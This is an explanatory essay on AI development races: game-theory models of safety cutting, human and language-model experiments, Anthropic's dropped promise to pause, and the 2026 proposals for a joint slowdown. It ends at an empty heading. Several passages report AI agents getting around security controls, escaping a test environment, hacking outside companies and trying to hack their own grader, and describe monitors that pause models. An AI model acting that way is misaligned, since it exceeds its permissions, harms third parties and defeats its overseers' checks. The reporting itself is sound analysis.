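In a long race the prize is so distant that earnings in each round decide which strategy spreads. Reciprocity works well there, especially if exposure is unlikely. With a benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, an unsafe speed of 1.5 and no chance of exposure, firms that always work safely hold their own against never-safe firms only if q is above 64%. Reciprocating firms do so from 25%, because they lose ground for one round and then match their rivals. If exposure is likely, always working safely is better, because a reciprocating firm that copies an unsafe rival also risks exposure.

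Reciprocity can also make firms more cautious than is profitable for them. With these numbers, two firms that both work safely earn more than two that both work unsafely only if q is above 50%. When q is between 25% and 50%, reciprocating firms keep each other working safely but earn less together than if both worked unsafely. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this range.

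In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else, and reciprocity doesn't help. A firm that reciprocates falls behind in the first round and never catches up, because its rival is just as fast from then on. Being exposed as unsafe also matters little, because the unsafe firm loses only one round's earnings and can still win the prize.

That leaves speed and the chance of disaster. Let the prize be worth 1 for each round of a safe race. Two safe firms get 1/2 each, and a safe firm gets nothing against an unsafe one. A never-safe firm expects s × (1 − q) against a safe firm, since it wins outright and finishes sooner, and half of that against its own kind. If it meets both kinds equally often, it does better than a safe firm when

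q < 1 − 1/(3s)

But two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones once q exceeds 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone.

| Chance of disaster if s = 1.5 | Strategy that spreads | Strategy that would earn firms most if all adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Never safe | Never safe |
| 33% to 78% | Never safe | Always safe |
| Above 78% | Always safe | Always safe |

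With five firms in each race, the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 94%. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one never-safe firm, and that firm wins the race.

The table counts only what developers earn. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the firm that caused it, and in a variant it also takes some or all of its rivals' earnings. Neither version includes harm to the public. A 30% chance of disaster therefore counts as a risk worth taking, which may be reasonable for a failed product but not for a system that could kill bystanders. The same caveat applies to the later papers' warnings about over-regulation, which there means discouraging unsafe work that would have been profitable for the firms.

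The structure of an industry can shrink the dilemma zone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated up to about a thousand firms in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. Arranging the firms in a regular grid changed little, but networks in which a few firms have far more connections than the rest had much less unsafe work under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected developers. The simulations assume that every firm is willing to copy a more successful neighbour, which may not be true of a determined holdout.

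### Rewards and penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two strategies to the short race. Firms using either strategy work safely and give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. A punishing firm slows down any rival that worked unsafely in the previous round, and a rewarding firm speeds up a rival that worked safely. In practice, punishing could mean reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and rewarding could mean sharing knowledge or staff.

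Punishment works under a wider range of conditions. It reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. If it is harsh enough to stop both firms, firms that punish are not outcompeted anywhere in the zone. In ordinary cooperation games, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target. A race for a single prize is different because a punisher gains a lot by keeping an unsafe rival from finishing.

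A reward has to add more speed than it costs. If g is the recipient's gain in speed minus the giver's loss, rewarding firms hold their own against never-safe firms when

q > 1 − (1 + g)/(3s)

With s = 1.5, a net gain of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 78% to 67%, and a net gain of 1.5 lowers it to 44%. Firms that give rewards then lose out to safe firms that accept rewards but give none. Those firms lose to never-safe firms, and the cycle starts again. Han and colleagues found that rewards reduced unsafe work more than penalties did only when the rewards were large and the recipient gained much more speed than the giver lost, for instance 3 units gained for 1.5 lost.

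Below the dilemma zone, the comparison is reversed. Cheap and powerful penalties suppress unsafe work even though firms would earn more from it, while rewards don't change the outcome. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when a high risk is clear early on, as with new aircraft and medical products. This advice is based only on developers' earnings. If misjudging a dangerous technology could cause irreversible harm, a needless penalty might be a less serious mistake than a reward too weak to work.

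Penalties also require somebody to find the holdout and slow it down. Rewards don't, but in this model they don't beat a holdout directly. Firms race in pairs, so a rewarding firm that meets a never-safe rival has nobody to help and loses. Rewards help only when careful firms meet each other, by making safe work more profitable and more widely copied. Several careful firms that pooled their knowledge in a single larger race might outrun a holdout, perhaps even one they didn't know about, but a two-firm model cannot test this.

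### Pledges that bind only those who sign

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, try to avoid penalising useful risk-taking by allowing punishment only of firms that break a safety pledge. Before a race, each firm may offer to pledge to work safely. The pledge is conditional and takes effect only if both firms sign. If a signatory breaks it, the other firm or an outside institution can slow the violator down. A firm that declines to sign may work unsafely without penalty.

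Refusing still has a price, because a willing signatory that meets a refusal works unsafely too. In the short race the holdout now expects s × (1 − q)/2 whoever it meets, half of what it got from racing past a safe firm, while two signatories get 1/2 each. Leaving aside cheats and the cost of signing, it pays to sign when

q > 1 − 1/s

With s = 1.5, firms would want to sign whenever the chance of disaster is above 33%, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. This is also the threshold above which joint safety earns them more. Below it, they would decline to sign, and nobody would punish them.

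A firm that signs and then works unsafely could still collect the full s × (1 − q), so the pledge needs sanctions. If the firms must do the punishing, some signatories will let others bear the burden; an outside institution avoids this problem. Han and colleagues found that pledges backed by sanctions from either the firms or an institution produced more safe work in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without suppressing unsafe work where it benefited the firms. They report similar levels of safety in a version where willing signatories stay safe even without an agreement, so the threat to race in return may not fully explain the result.

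None of this protects anyone from a firm that refuses regardless. In the main version of the model, its refusal leads both firms to race unsafely. With s = 1.5, a firm that puts the chance of disaster below 33% would refuse.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

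Participants raced in pairs, each playing a company. In each round, a safe choice moved the company 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival played safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race, with a probability proportional to its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

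| Maximum risk | People analysed | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, also did not predict how they played. The 10% group chose unsafe work more often, but the researchers added this group later and its members had different backgrounds: 69% were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players.

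The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. The odds that a player would choose unsafe work were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated relationship reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe work again. Fernández Domingos and Han ran all these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results.

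The rules gave players a strong incentive to make some unsafe choices, so a large number of them doesn't show that people were reckless. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average that the rules imply, and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe shares the prize and ends with 59 units. One unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, so the expected payoff is 99 units.

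Coming second was also safer in the experiment than it would be in a race to build dangerous AI, where a catastrophe would harm the runner-up too. In the 90% group, a player who always chose unsafe work against a rival who did the same could expect 6.8 units over nine rounds. A player who chose safe work once and then copied that rival would stay half a step behind, avoid the risk and keep 16.6 units. The experiment is more like a race in which a hasty company ruins its own product than one in which it endangers everybody.

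The participants were online workers with an average age of 28, who received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. Companies decide through boards, lawyers and investors, with billions at stake, and larger stakes could make them either more careful or more ruthless. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often a company would cut corners. The tendency to respond to another player's unsafe choice with an unsafe choice is more likely to carry over to companies, since people also tend to reciprocate in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

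Players saw their rival's choice after every round, so nobody could cheat in secret. They could not talk, sign a pledge, or reward or punish each other. The argument for preferring one of these measures to another still relies on simulations. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and liability among the things to test next.

### Language models in the same race

Language models are a cheap substitute for human players, but results can vary widely between models. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven models play the two-company race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe work 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people.

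GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% was the closest to people's, but its games followed different patterns. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. GPT-5-nano played in one of three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time.

Some models responded to danger far more strongly than people did. Gemini-3-Flash chose unsafe work every time when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing unsafe work to almost never choosing it. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. Adding more companies had no consistent effect on the two models tested with larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between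 84% and 87%. These results are weak evidence against the theoretical prediction that races with more companies are more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of companies and each condition had only ten races.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated company may therefore be careful or reckless mainly because of how the experimenter described its executive.

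It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models may be much more accurate, but results like these are still better evidence about particular models and prompts than about how AI companies would behave.

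### Role-play with secrets and treaties

Players in a role-play exercise can do things the experiment ruled out, such as negotiating, spying and secretly breaking promises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants in four teams. Two teams played governments, usually the United States and China, and two played technology companies. Each turn, a team divided up its research effort and chose up to two policy actions of any kind, which it could keep secret. A facilitator decided what happened. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

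When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own work. In most games, teams used underhand tactics in private while condemning them in public. In one example, a company signs a treaty against advancing AI until the necessary safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events.

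Agreements that teams negotiated hastily near the end of a game usually failed to satisfy both governments, and breaches often led to cyberattacks or military force in the closing minutes. Games went best when the teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to believe that a good outcome often depends on assuring each state that it will keep its autonomy, which makes states less afraid of coming second.

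These are the impressions of three facilitators who helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the frequency of racing partly reflects the design. Late betrayals may also be more common in the game than in reality, because a team that breaks a deal in the last few minutes has little time to face the consequences. The sessions cannot show how likely a real agreement is to fail.

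These experiments and simulations are more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail. In the race models of Han and his co-authors, a firm cannot change its chance of exposure. In Intelligence Rising, however, teams worked hard to hide their own research and uncover that of others. To deter the lone holdout in the five-firm example, the chance of exposure would have to be 70% even when the company was actively concealing its work.

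## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

In most of the race models, a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still promised in September 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its technology. This was close to a unilateral commitment, a promise that a developer keeps whatever its rivals do. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because its rivals might not pause too.

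### The promise and its exceptions

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that this was because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

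The promise always had exceptions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could envisage a "substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency", but only in consultation with governments. Such an emergency meant that a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2.0, of October 2024, contained a much wider exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

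A competitor with weaker safeguards is much more likely than a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. So from 2024, Anthropic had a way out of its promise in the situation where keeping it would hurt the company most. It could also rewrite the policy, and has done so eight times. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay defending the 2026 rewrite, stresses that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The essay also concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

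Even with these exceptions, the promise changed what Anthropic did. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. That month it also narrowed the standard's security rules, so it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Anthropic may well be right, but the change also shows how easily a company can adjust a standard just as it comes into force.

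### Why Anthropic gave it up

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic justifies it by arguing that the danger to the world depends on all frontier developers together. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one of them paused development to work on safety while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

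Anthropic also had practical reasons to replace the promise. It had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would alarm other companies and governments into acting with it, but it turned out to be hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments moved slowly. The safeguards required at higher risk levels also looked impossible for one company to build. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

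Anthropic admitted the problem rather than defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to keep the old promise. It divided the policy into what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two parts differ most on AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, to run ambitious security projects, and to test its models for hidden goals. It recommends a far stricter standard for the industry but does not promise to meet it by itself. Under that standard, a developer should be able to show that its models would give little help in causing a catastrophe, even to malicious insiders with the most access, up to its own chief executive.

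Many of Anthropic's own plans are now public goals instead of firm commitments. The company publishes a roadmap of these goals, grades its progress, and issues a risk report every three to six months in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The new policy still contains duties to publish, to submit to outside review in some cases, and to delay under certain conditions, so the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes too far when he concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". His stronger criticism is that Anthropic has given up a softly binding promise that it was reluctant to break and that, by its own account, had been good for safety.

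### Would a pause backfire?

Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while reckless ones race ahead, has not yet arisen. Its claim that rivals would not match a pause is therefore a forecast, and the record since 2023 only partly supports it. Within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later installed similar filters against bioweapons. So competitors do copy safety measures, at least when these are much less burdensome than halting training.

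Events in September 2026 came closer to testing this. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Fortune (2026) described new controls at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes and automatically pauses a model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. This shows that a leading company will slow down after a safety incident of its own, but it is weaker evidence that one would slow down because a competitor had.

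If no other developer matches a pause, whether it makes the world less safe depends on what makes the race dangerous. In Gan's model, one laboratory's near-total halt still lowers the risk, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* only a halt by the leader helps, and only until another developer overtakes it. A full halt doesn't increase the danger in either model. A pause backfires only if it matters who is in front, either because the careful developer would handle a dangerous system better or because it can use its position to make the others more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the first case, in which a completely safe team that never wins does no good.

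Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies mostly on influencing other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a responsible company sets off a "Race to the Top" by publishing safety methods that others can adopt and attracting recruits who care about them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, because it can do more to raise the others' standards, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

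Other developers have adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require them, which fits this account. This is weaker support for staying in the lead, because Anthropic inspired its rivals' frameworks in 2023, when OpenAI had the strongest model. Amodei accepts that a company can have some influence from further back. Anthropic also had that influence while its promise to pause was in force. The evidence therefore supports staying close enough to the frontier that competitors pay attention, which a company might still manage if it paused for some months.

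Another problem with the argument is that any frontier developer can use it. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each believe they are more careful than the others, each has a reason to keep going, and all of them may be sincere.

### Appendix A, case by case

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Most of the commitments there take effect only if rivals are far behind or have taken comparable care. They depend on which models count as "highly capable", Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

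A model can cross that threshold in two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grew 9-fold each year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

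| Case | Trigger | Evidence needed | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can or until the lead is gone |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
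| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A leader's duty to delay has the same limit as a leader's slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A two-month lead allows at most about two months of delay, however dangerous the AI system is. The duty also applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, so the possibility of a hidden developer could be enough to free Anthropic from it.

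The clause on strong competitors applies only if all of them show that their safeguards are strong. If there are four and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Anthropic is also promising only to match rivals that are already careful. If every developer adopted this clause, a single developer with weak safeguards would have to catch up before continuing. But if two had weak safeguards, each could point to the other, and neither would have to catch up. As in the stag hunt, it would be stable for all developers to be careful, and also for all of them to be careless.

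General upleveling covers improvements that are cheap enough to copy. It could raise standards steadily, but it does little about expensive safeguards, which are the ones a company racing for the lead is most tempted to skip.

Anthropic decides whether any of these cases applies. A designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy. That officer and the chief executive make the final decision on risk reports and the development plans that depend on them. Outside reviewers can publish their criticism but can't stop a model. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which case applies and will have to use its best judgement.

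The appendix leaves out the case of a close rival with weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic is not in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures, so it has no duty to delay. It may still have to adopt a safeguard that another competitor uses and that imposes little burden. This case matters most for cooperation with a holdout, because a single reckless developer near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, even if everyone else is careful.

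Anthropic has not promised to race in that case. After readers asked about it, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic has also promised that if it judges the risk from the industry's AI to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers create that risk anyway, it will compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. This procedure makes it harder for Anthropic to follow a reckless rival quietly, but it does not penalize the rival.

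### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors have also said that their safeguards could depend on what other developers do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It noted that some precautions do much less good if only one company takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar measures.

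When nobody knows how careful a competitor is, OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's leaves it free to continue. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival is reckless. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. OpenAI also set itself a minimum, which is to keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but this would require little if the rival had almost none. DeepMind's clause sets no standard of evidence and no minimum.

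Clauses like these protect a careful company from losing to a holdout. But when several companies have them, one holdout can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards, and each company that does so gives the rest another reason to follow.

### The threshold Anthropic has met

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of successive filings. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as acceleration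 that has already happened.

The announcement does not settle whether Appendix A applies. Anthropic told investors it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy. Its plans for security, logging and alignment testing at this threshold are the part that most clearly applies. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 of July as the newest, so the company has not rewritten Appendix A in response.

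Neither case in the appendix clearly fits the public evidence, so Anthropic may already be in the gap between them. The duty on a leader requires that Anthropic has a highly capable model or will soon have one, and the filing gives no date for the future models it refers to. It also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". The case of strong competitors requires strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, which is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's escaped model in September.

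Much depends on whether Anthropic judges itself fairly, and its record is mixed. It wrote the threshold, measures its own progress against it and has revised it twice in 2026. In April it specified that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools made that progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This reading is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

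In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76 times a year instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute was therefore over a narrow margin, and a sensible outsider could have sided with Anthropic.

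Outsiders without that access can't check the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable in a race, and it is also why Anthropic's commitments depend on rivals. But the redactions leave competitors unable to confirm how careful Anthropic is, and any conditional commitment they made would depend on confirming that.

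There is also evidence that Anthropic has been candid. After the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In November it gave investors unwelcome news nine days before its shares began trading, and admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, and no comparable penalty backs the Responsible Scaling Policy.

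### A pause without a promise

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he proposes, not as a duty under Appendix A. He had also presented an earlier decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company as a voluntary step towards those laws.

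Defenders of the 2026 rewrite can point out that Anthropic has now paused without a promise obliging it to. The delay also weakens Anthropic's argument against unilateral pauses, since the company evidently believes it can stop training for six weeks without losing its influence. But under the old promise, the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were adequate. Now Anthropic chooses the length, and competitors can't predict what it will do next time.

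Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized this as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from AI of extreme capability, so the waits would add 12 weeks in all. Amodei calls the wait a small first step, and a company acting alone may not be able to accept a much longer delay. Two weeks gives rivals little advantage but also does little to make the public safer.

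OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These rules would bind every developer, but proposing them does not commit OpenAI to match Anthropic's six weeks.

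## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

If a rule bound every developer, a careful company would not have to slow down alone. During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies came to support a joint slowdown. Employees of these companies published a letter in July, and Amodei published a plan in September and outlined legislation in November. The companies mostly offered support for a slowdown by everyone, and they rely on governments to deal with any developer that refuses.

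### From a letter to a plan

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it wanted a pause to cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries. One holdout near the frontier could therefore keep Anthropic's offer from taking effect.

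On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,324 when Willison (2026) described it on 2 August.

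The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but none of them promised to use it. In a company statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI expected a need for pacing only "at some point in the future". Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it. Meta employees also signed it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Meta, which held out in September, therefore had employees who wanted a way to cooperate.

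On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

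He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He believes an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. This doesn't explain how to get every company to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, collected tens of thousands of signatures for a six-month pause, and no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

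### What each chief promised

Berkowitz recorded the times of the replies to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied an hour later. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

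| Who | What he said | What kind of promise it was |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators | Unconditional |
| Amodei | Companies should set common limits on the speed of progress | Depends on coordination and government support |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Endorsement only |
| Altman | "We need to pace the frontier", without waiting for a waiver | Endorsement, with an intention to act |
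| Hassabis | The direction is correct, but the details need working through | Endorsement only |

The three replies that Berkowitz quotes give no speed or date, so nobody could later show that Musk, Altman or Hassabis had broken his word. Endorsements can still help in a stag hunt, where each developer mainly needs reason to believe that the others want to cooperate. But a developer that meant to keep racing could easily have made the same ones.

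Altman took a more expensive step in an interview the day before. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. Postponing a listing may ease pressure from investors, but it does not limit how fast a company trains its models.

### Three steps, and who could refuse them

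Amodei wants companies to keep developing AI, but at a pace that gives them enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, which governments and companies don't have to take in order.

| Step | Who could refuse | What the plan does then |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside every frontier company | Any company | Calls on governments to require them |
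| Common safety standards and speed limits in democracies | A company, or a government that will not help | Relies on government support |
| Coordination with authoritarian states | Above all, China | Lets democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows, and keeps export controls |

None of the steps deals with a hidden developer. A government can require evaluators only in companies it knows about, and nobody can tell how large the lead is if a rival is hidden.

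### How an evaluator makes a promise checkable

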